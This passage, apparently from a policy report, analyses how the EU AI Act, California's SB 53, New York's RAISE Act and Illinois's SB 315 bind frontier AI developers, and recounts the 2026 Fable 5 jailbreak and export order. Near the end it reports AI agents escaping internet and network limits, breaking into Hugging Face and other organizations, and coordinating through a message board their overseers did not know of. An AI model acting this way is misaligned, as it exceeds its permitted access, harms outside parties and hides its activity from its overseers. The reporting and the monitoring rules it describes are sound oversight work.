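Next, the developer compares the estimate with the criteria in its framework and adds a safety margin. The margin has to allow for abilities the tests failed to bring out, improvements after testing, and users who get around the safeguards. It serves the same purpose as the buffer in Karnofsky's example.

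If the risk is unacceptable, or is likely to become so soon, the developer must add safeguards, hold back or withdraw the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment before proceeding. It must complete this process before release. It also runs lighter tests throughout development, at points it chooses in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computation.

### Outside testers and the model report

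Outside evaluators normally have to test the model before release as well. The code exempts a developer if its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exemption reflects the shortage of outside auditors that Shevlane and colleagues pointed out in 2023.

After release, the developer must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model has a chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, evaluators must be able to see that too. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules on disclosure, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. CAISI has no comparable protection, and the administration stopped it from publishing its own assessments.

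The developer reports all this to the AI Office in a Model Report, where it must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, how it decided to go ahead, and which foreseeable changes would undermine its argument. The report includes all evaluation results relevant to the risks and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can use the samples to check whether a low score reflects a weak model or a badly designed test. Developers generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

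Two details weaken the report as a check on release. First, officials are entitled to see it only when the model reaches the market, and the AI Office can let a developer acting in good faith send the complete version up to 15 business days later if an interim report explains why the risks are acceptable. Second, a developer may remove what its country's national security laws require it to hide, though the report is otherwise unredacted. An American company might therefore have to leave out what it learned from CAISI's classified tests.

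The public gets less information, because developers publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive information.

### The code's rule and a company's own scaling condition

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, compared the code with companies' frameworks. It described the code's rule on proceeding as a basis for "go/no-go decisions" on development, release and use. The comparison included version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which still contained the company's commitment to pause.

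| Question | Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what risk is acceptable? | Anthropic | The developer, which must justify its criteria to the AI Office |
| What can an unacceptable result hold back? | Release, and further training if security against theft is too weak | Development, release and use |
| Is there an exception for careless competitors? | Yes | None in the rule itself |
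| Who sees changes to the rules? | The public, before they take effect | The AI Office, within five business days of the developer's final approval |
| What if the developer ignores its promise? | No penalty under the policy | The Commission may investigate and can fine the developer if it finds a breach of the Act |

The code is stricter on paper because it covers every unacceptable systemic risk at every stage. However, its specific instructions are mostly about the market, such as withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, and it does not specify when developers must interrupt a training run.

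One objection is that developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, accepts that developers choose how much risk to tolerate, but argues that they can't change this just before releasing a model, because they have to fix their criteria beforehand. The framework must be final at least two weeks before release, which is a real protection, but a company that foresees a bad result could update its framework with looser criteria well before then. It would have to record and explain the change and show the AI Office that the new criteria still kept risk acceptable. An official could then reject the explanation, which nobody outside Anthropic could do when it rewrote its policy.

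Anthropic's current policy may be an early test of how strictly the AI Office will enforce the code. Version 3.0 lets the company proceed when the overall danger from AI is high, provided its own model adds little to it. The code covers risks "stemming from the model", which a developer might argue means only the risk its model adds. The code applies similar reasoning to theft, exempting a model from its security commitments if a more capable one is already free to download. But if the AI Office allowed this argument for release decisions, every developer in a close race could say that its competitors had already created the danger, and the rule against proceeding would rarely stop anyone.

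### Who signed and what refusal changes

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the part relevant to dangerous-capability testing. The total overstates how widely the safety rules have been adopted, because many signatories are small companies unlikely to have a model with systemic risk.

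Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Of the eight developers in the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are missing from the Commission's list of signatories. All four have released powerful models that anyone can download, and a developer can't effectively recall such a model once copies have spread.

Refusing the code doesn't exempt a company from the Act. If Meta offers its models in Europe, it must still evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, and it faces the same fines. It has to prove compliance by "alternative adequate means" and tell the AI Office how it intends to do so. Signatories get a more predictable route with less paperwork, because the Commission and the member states' AI Board have endorsed the code as an adequate way to show compliance.

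Meta avoids the explicit promise not to proceed. The Commission could argue that Article 55 requires much the same restraint, but it would have to rely on a general duty to reduce risk. With a signatory, it could cite the company's own tiers and test results. Even then, breaking the code isn't automatically an offense, so the Commission must still show a breach of the Act. Following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance either, although the Commission has to consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

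The claim that the whole program moved into EU law is therefore too strong. EU law requires dangerous-capability evaluation, but the clearest condition on scaling is in a document that developers can decline to sign.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

For the first year, the AI Office worked with developers to help them comply and had no power to fine them. In February 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described most efforts to manage risk as still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions "beginning to formalise some practices as legal requirements". Bengio had helped write the code, so he had little reason to understate its importance. At the end of 2025, the program was in European law, but a developer that ignored it faced no immediate penalty.

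The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, a few weeks after the enforcement powers took effect. As of October, these requests were the only formal steps on public record. The Commission had not announced a compulsory evaluation, a restriction on a model or a fine under these rules.

Two months is too short to judge a regulator that must gather evidence and hear a company's defense before fining it. The law may also influence companies without a fine. A developer that knows officials can demand its test records, and punish it for misleading answers, has a reason to test carefully and to hesitate before writing that a risk is acceptable. But outsiders can't easily see this effect, because the full reports go to the AI Office and the public gets summaries at most.

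Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, offers a useful standard for judging AI oversight. An accountable developer must reveal what it does, justify it to an independent body and face consequences if the justification fails. Rost looks for "demonstrated enforcement" as well as formal authority. The Act provides for disclosure, justification and consequences, but by October 2026 the Commission had publicly used only its power to demand information.

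The greater doubt is about the AI Office's capacity. It has limited staff and limited means to test frontier models, yet the system depends on officials who can tell a sound safety argument from a weak one. If seven companies each updated one report every six months, the Office would receive 14 detailed technical reports a year, in addition to those for new models. The Commission can hire outside experts, but it would compete for them with the developers and UK AISI.

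The Act's reach is also limited to the European market. If the Commission forced a developer to withdraw a model, the developer could still sell it in the United States, and someone there could use it to attack a European network. A company that needs European customers has good reason to make one model that satisfies the Commission and sell it everywhere, but the Act doesn't require it to. Developers elsewhere could also continue training a model that the Commission had rejected.

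## The case that the program moved into law: California, New York and Illinois

Unlike the European Union, a US state could stop an American company from building a model. California is the obvious candidate because it was home to 32 of the 50 leading AI companies on a Forbes list in 2024. That year its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made a frontier model's release depend on how dangerous the model was, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that make developers publish and follow their safety frameworks, but none of these laws forbids the release of a dangerous model.

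### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The protocol would have needed a testing procedure and rules precise enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them.

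The developer then had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It had to keep records that would let someone else repeat the tests. If the model posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, the developer could not release it or use it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. An independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year from 2026.

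This was close to what the program's founders wanted. It was stricter than EU law on one point, since a company could not have kept a dangerous model for its own research. It was weaker on training. The protocol had to state when the developer would order a full shutdown, including of training, but the developer chose those conditions. The bill also didn't define "unreasonable", so a court might have had to decide after a release whether the developer should have withheld the model.

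*California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reported that OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill. The Hill quoted Newsom's worry that a law aimed at the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. That is a good argument against using computing power to decide which models to regulate, but a poor one against holding back models that fail their tests. Yet the law Newsom signed a year later kept the computing threshold and dropped the restriction on release.

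### Three laws on one template

Newsom signed that law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *SB 53* (GovBuddy, 2025) requires each to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company handles ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testers and the security of model weights. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role outsiders played in them.

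The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. This requirement covers some of what the EU's AI Act may miss, though the public can't see the summaries.

SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it sets and assesses thresholds and to report the results of whatever assessments its framework calls for, but it doesn't specify any test the developer must run. A framework with no tests would probably break the law, but one with easy tests might not.

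New York started with a stronger bill. An early 2025 draft of its RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required yearly audits, allowed the attorney general to seek court orders, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 still contained the prohibition, according to the National Law Review.

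Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December but negotiated changes to it with lawmakers. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* records that she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment repealed the original text, replaced it with a close copy of SB 53, and dropped the prohibition.

The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is still somewhat stricter than California's law. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, can write rules and demand further reports. Large developers must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This requirement resembles a license, but the New York State Senate's text requires only information such as the company's owners, addresses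 and contacts. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day.

Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that the law closely followed the definitions and thresholds of the California and New York laws. Its main addition is a compulsory annual audit by an independent third party, which no other state requires.

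| Question | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act as amended, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Mainly developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California |
| Is testing required? | Yes, before release or internal use | Only the tests in the developer's own framework, with a published summary | As in California | As in California |
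| Does an outsider check? | Yes, a yearly audit | No, but developers must disclose any outside testing | As in California | Yes, a yearly audit from 2028 |
| Can a result forbid release? | Yes, if it shows an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Only if the developer's framework says so | As in California | As in California |
| What is the maximum penalty? | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent, for violations that caused harm or threatened public safety | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

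SB 53 imposes only a narrow duty to report incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around limits on their internet access during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. The break-in could still have qualified under a clause on models that deceive their developer to escape its controls. But that clause applies only outside tests designed to provoke such deception, and only if the behavior shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so a company could dispute whether it had to report the incident.

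New York copied these definitions. *The FRONTIER Act*, a federal bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, uses similar wording but counts any loss of control as an incident, even if no one is hurt.

### If a developer weakens its own framework

All three laws make a company's framework enforceable, which improves on the voluntary promises of 2023 and 2024. A state attorney general can now sue a developer that ignores its framework, whereas before SB 53 the developer faced embarrassment at most.

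Suppose a developer's framework promises to hold back any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until a red team can no longer get past the model's safeguards. If a new model has this ability and the developer releases it while the red team is still getting through, the developer has broken its framework and California can seek up to $1 million.

But the developer could delete the promise from its framework before the release. SB 53 then requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification doesn't need official approval, so the developer can release the model legally. It could publish the change almost a month after the release, although the state might argue that leaving the old promise on its website in the meantime was misleading. Under the EU's code of practice, by contrast, the AI Office can reject a developer's reasons for a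 change.

The developer would still have to publish a summary of the bad result when it released the model. It could redact details that threatened public safety or its trade secrets, but it could not lie about the risk. A company might well prefer a delay to that publicity. But the pressure would come from the disclosure requirement, which would apply equally to a company that had never promised to withhold a model.

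Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that a law should also require reasonable protections and forbid the release of models with unreasonable catastrophic risks. It recommended New York's RAISE Act as the better template, but four months later New York amended the act to remove those requirements.

A developer can also keep its stronger promises out of the framework that SB 53 requires. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. SB 53 therefore may not have let California enforce the commitment to pause that Anthropic dropped two months later.

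Companies can also avoid being held to their frameworks by wording them vaguely. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the frameworks of three leading companies on outside testing. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise it "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". A state would struggle to prove that a company had broken any of these promises. Companies used such phrases before the laws existed, but the laws give their lawyers a new reason to prefer them.

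The fines are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of revenue for any company that meets the $500 million threshold, and 0.005 percent for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The EU could fine that company up to 3 percent of its revenue. A state might count several violations in one release, but SB 53 has no rule for counting them. The law also doesn't expressly give the attorney general the power to have a model withdrawn.

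### Audits and auditors

Illinois's audit requirement addresses one weakness in the other laws, under which a developer largely reports on its own compliance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publication alone can't create justified trust, because many important details are properly confidential and take expertise to interpret. An auditor can examine the confidential records and tell the public whether the company's account is accurate.

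The audit, however, covers only "compliance with the requirements of this Section", as Charnock and colleagues quote the law, and those requirements include following the company's own framework. A company with a weak framework could follow it faithfully and get an excellent report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge a company against outside standards as well, including best practice in its industry.

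Even a narrow audit could catch lapses like those Anthropic reported in its own first-year review if they happened at a company less willing to admit them. How much an auditor finds will depend on what the company lets it see.

Lawmakers amended the bill after hearing from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency, among others. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that the changes clarified who could be an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. The law takes effect in January 2027, but audits are not required until 2028. As of December 2026, therefore, no American developer has had to undergo an audit of its frontier safety practices under a state law.

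California addressed AI auditors in September 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal for the state to approve private bodies that would certify AI systems, with some protection from lawsuits for developers that earned a certificate. AB 1405 began as a proposal to make AI auditors register with the state and meet standards of independence. Neither proposal required developers to hire an auditor. Such measures could improve the supply and quality of auditors, but SB 53 still doesn't require frontier developers to use them.

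### The first allegation under SB 53

Only California's law, SB 53, was in force during 2026, and the first public accusation that a company had broken it came within weeks. On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as "High" in cyber capability as a precaution. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behavior for a model at this level, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not following its own framework.

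OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework required those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to act on its own over long periods. It said its tests gave no sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office declined to say whether it was investigating, and the state appears to have brought no public case over the release.

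The dispute shows both the value and the limits of the law. The Midas Project, a watchdog, could point to a legal duty, and OpenAI had to explain publicly how it read its own rules. But the company had written the ambiguous sentence, judged whether the model met the condition in it, and could rewrite it for the next release. The Midas Project couldn't take the question to court, because only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

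That leaves enforcement to an office with many other responsibilities and no duty to explain why it doesn't act. But SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report violations to the attorney general, and their reports might provide better evidence than an outsider could gather. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymized information about these reports each year, so the public should get some idea of how often employees make them.

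### The threat of a federal override

A federal law could override these state laws. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December, President Trump instead targeted state AI laws through an executive order on a national policy framework for AI. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose access to some federal broadband money. The order also called for a proposal to Congress for a single national standard.

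An executive order can't repeal a state statute. The task force has to persuade a court that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, and there was no federal frontier-safety statute for SB 53 to conflict with. The order suggested arguing that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on the sale of pork even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

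A free-speech challenge might have better prospects. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they moderated content. A developer could argue that a compulsory safety framework also forces it to speak. A state could reply that facts about a dangerous product are different from opinions about what people post.

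Congress could override the state laws more directly. The bipartisan draft that Obernolte backed in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, but Congress had not passed an override by the start of December, and California, New York and Illinois still had their laws. The Democrats' new majorities make an override without strong federal rules less likely, but some Democrats supported the June draft, so it is still possible.

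The states already defer to federal rules in some cases. SB 53 yields to any federal law that preempts it and to any federal contract that strictly conflicts with it. California can also let developers satisfy its incident-reporting rules by meeting equivalent federal ones. Illinois goes further, since its emergency management agency must, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, designate any federal requirements that are at least as strict as the state's on incident reports, risk mitigation and audits.

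The strongest arguments for one national rule are practical. A developer can't sensibly train one model for Chicago and another for New York, so the strictest large state may set policy for people who never voted for its legislators. The federal government also has classified information about weapons and a testing center with access to unreleased models, and no state has either. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers at Skadden, warned of an "emerging patchwork". A company that has a serious incident will soon face different deadlines and agencies in different states.

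The states can reply that the patchwork is unusually consistent. Davis Wright Tremaine saw the same Illinois law as evidence of a common model, because most of its definitions and duties match those in California and New York. Filing similar reports with three offices is a small burden for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The states' better argument is that the federal government has offered nothing comparable in return. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so if Congress overrode the state laws and left only the accord, developers would no longer have a legal duty in the United States to publish a framework or follow it.

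Americans for Responsible Innovation accepted a federal law but objected to copying SB 53 into one. It wanted a federal agency that could set safety standards and enforce them on companies. A national version of SB 53 that overrode state laws would extend disclosure to every state, but it could also end Illinois's audits and stop any state from restoring SB 1047's restriction on release.

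## Whether test results still delay or stop models

No US law lets a bad test result block a frontier model, and by October 2026 the European Commission had not used its power to stop one. But developers have held back several models since 2025, and in June 2026 the US government forced two off the market. These cases show whether anyone had stated a threshold in advance, who decided, and whether the developer could have gone ahead anyway.

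### Two releases with stronger safeguards and no known delay

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The company said it had ruled out the lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons capability for every earlier model, but could not do so for Opus 4 because the model had improved so much on related tasks. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but its policy required ASL-3 if it could not rule that out. The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic launched the model on the day it announced them.

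Skipping the safeguards would have broken Anthropic's own policy, but the company could change what the policy required. Version 2.2 narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 had to protect the model's weights from. The change may have been sensible, but it came eight days before the launch of the first model that needed the standard.

OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. The company treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release. It said this was a precaution, and that it lacked definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had outlined stronger safeguards, wider testing and extra security controls in June 2025, when its models were approaching that level, according to its *Responding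 to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Both cases fit Karnofsky's design, in which a developer that expects to reach a threshold prepares early and may never need to pause. But neither developer had to delay a release, so we can't tell from these cases whether either would have.

### Mythos Preview, restricted without a threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic declined to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave access to about 40 organizations, by Mitchell's count, through a scheme called Project Glasswing. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout*, they included companies that maintain critical infrastructure, which could use the model to find and patch their own vulnerabilities.

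No threshold required Anthropic to restrict the model. The company had removed cyber operations from its Responsible Scaling Policy two months earlier, in the same rewrite that dropped the promise to pause. No government had ordered the restriction either. Anthropic could have sold the model to everyone but chose to give up the revenue.

The public waited about two months for a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, which came with heavy safeguards. In the month before that launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. This is strong evidence that a test result can change a release without a binding promise. But nobody could have predicted the decision from Anthropic's policy, which would also have allowed the opposite decision.

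### How a jailbreak led to an export order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look like part of a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work.

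The US government, UK AISI and several private organizations had helped Anthropic attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) put the total effort at thousands of hours. No tester found a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting many kinds of forbidden help from a model. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks would probably turn up.

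Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found one within days. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding.

Accounts differ on how the finding reached the White House. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two people familiar with Amazon who said that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on 11 June during a scheduled call about something else. Officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but added that he worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models. A source in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which draws on Politico's reporting, said instead that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback.

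The next day officials pressed Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Amodei joined three calls with Bessent, Lutnick and other officials, and argued that they had misunderstood a narrow problem. A senior White House official, quoted in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, described the eventual order as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". People on Anthropic's side said the demand came without warning and with a 90-minute deadline. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon.

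### The legal instrument

Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter required a Commerce Department license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason for the restriction, but he didn't order Anthropic to shut anything down.

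US export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The order therefore also covered foreign residents without permanent status and some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department privately tell a single company that it now needs a license. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

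The restriction's legal basis was uncertain. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited a regulation that covers military-intelligence users from specific countries, including Russia and China, but he restricted foreigners from all countries. He also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

The harder legal question was whether using a model counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that being able to access a technology doesn't by itself count as a release of it. The department could reply that a foreign company might ask a model a huge number of questions and train a rival on the answers.

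Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and found a plausible legal framework for the order. On one theory, particular answers, such as help with a cyberattack, could themselves be controlled technology. But he noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

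### Whether the finding justified the order

Anthropic tried the tasks from the Amazon technique on other models. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers only what was already widely available.

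David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a very different account, according to Rozenshtein's summary. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The government may also have had motives that had little to do with the finding. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' comparable models. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single source's claim that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this concern with it.

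The best defense of the order is that it was cautious, whether or not the finding was grave. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026), an export lawyer argues that if officials thought a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical merits afterwards. An if-then commitment is also cautious, but a developer's framework identifies the danger. Lutnick identified none, so Anthropic couldn't know what evidence would get the order lifted.

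### CAISI's test and the terms of return

Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the technique in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". The administration had stopped CAISI from publishing assessments of particular models that month, so the public has only Anthropic's summary of its findings.

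Because CAISI praised the original safeguards so highly, its test gives little support for taking the model away from every customer, though strong safeguards can still have a gap worth closing. CAISI also ran the test after the order. A private company's researchers made the finding that prompted the order, even though government testers had examined the safeguards before launch.

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, he let approved organizations use Mythos 5 because "appropriate safeguards are in place" (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after switching it off.

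In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on the release of future models, according to Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The department reserved the right to impose the license requirement again, according to Baran (2026), *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Less than a month earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which has a clause against mandatory licensing.

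OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the full launch until July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." It's hard to say how voluntary OpenAI's agreement was, because its main competitor had just lost two models after refusing a similar request.

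### Anthropic's call for a statutory process

Anthropic objected to how the government had used its power, but not to the power itself. On 12 June it said that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent, fair and clear statutory process based on technical facts. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued that the government should have this power when third-party assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favoritism. When the controls ended, Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers.

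It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn the result into an attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain the technique

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. With a scale like this, the company and the government could have disagreed about something specific on 12 June. The scale would still need a score at which a model must be taken off the market, and someone other than the developer would have to assign the scores.

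The order did show that the government could stop a frontier model within hours, which neither the 2023 nor the 2026 executive order on AI authorized it to do. Just Security warned that without broader safety rules, the department might be left with only more one-off, private directives. Hoefer worried that such decisions would add up to something like a rule before anyone had designed one.

### Pauses that followed incidents

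Some of the longest interruptions of 2026 came after AI agents had already broken into outside systems. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also hacked four other services, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI staff later said the agents had been collaborating for months through a message board that employees didn't know about. METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

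OpenAI immediately paused research in which its frontier models could run code or use tools that reached the internet, and decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behavior) on the latest models the company planned to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Forlini reported that OpenAI had never paused any part of its development over safety before.

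OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have "Critical" cyber abilities. The order of events suggests that the attack mattered more for the two-week pause, although OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August. By then, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI staff had already told a security conference that the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security. In September, OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks after the incident to strengthen its training infrastructure. Both reasons probably contributed to the longer hold on the largest run, which was for future versions of Astra.

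One of OpenAI's repairs is a small if-then commitment. Automated monitors now check training and evaluation runs in which its more capable models use tools, and OpenAI aims to have them alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. The rule has a clear trigger and consequence, but it pauses a particular run in response to a model's behavior. It doesn't hold back a model because of its capabilities, as a scaling condition would.

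Anthropic had similar trouble, disclosing on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations. On 31 August it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused again, this time stopping all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that got past a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it instead to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

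These pauses are evidence that developers can stop expensive work quickly when they want to, but poor evidence that evaluation results still constrain scaling, because the program was supposed to catch the danger before anyone got hurt. In the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases, the evaluations themselves created the opportunity for a break-in, and some of the pauses then reduced testing.

### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

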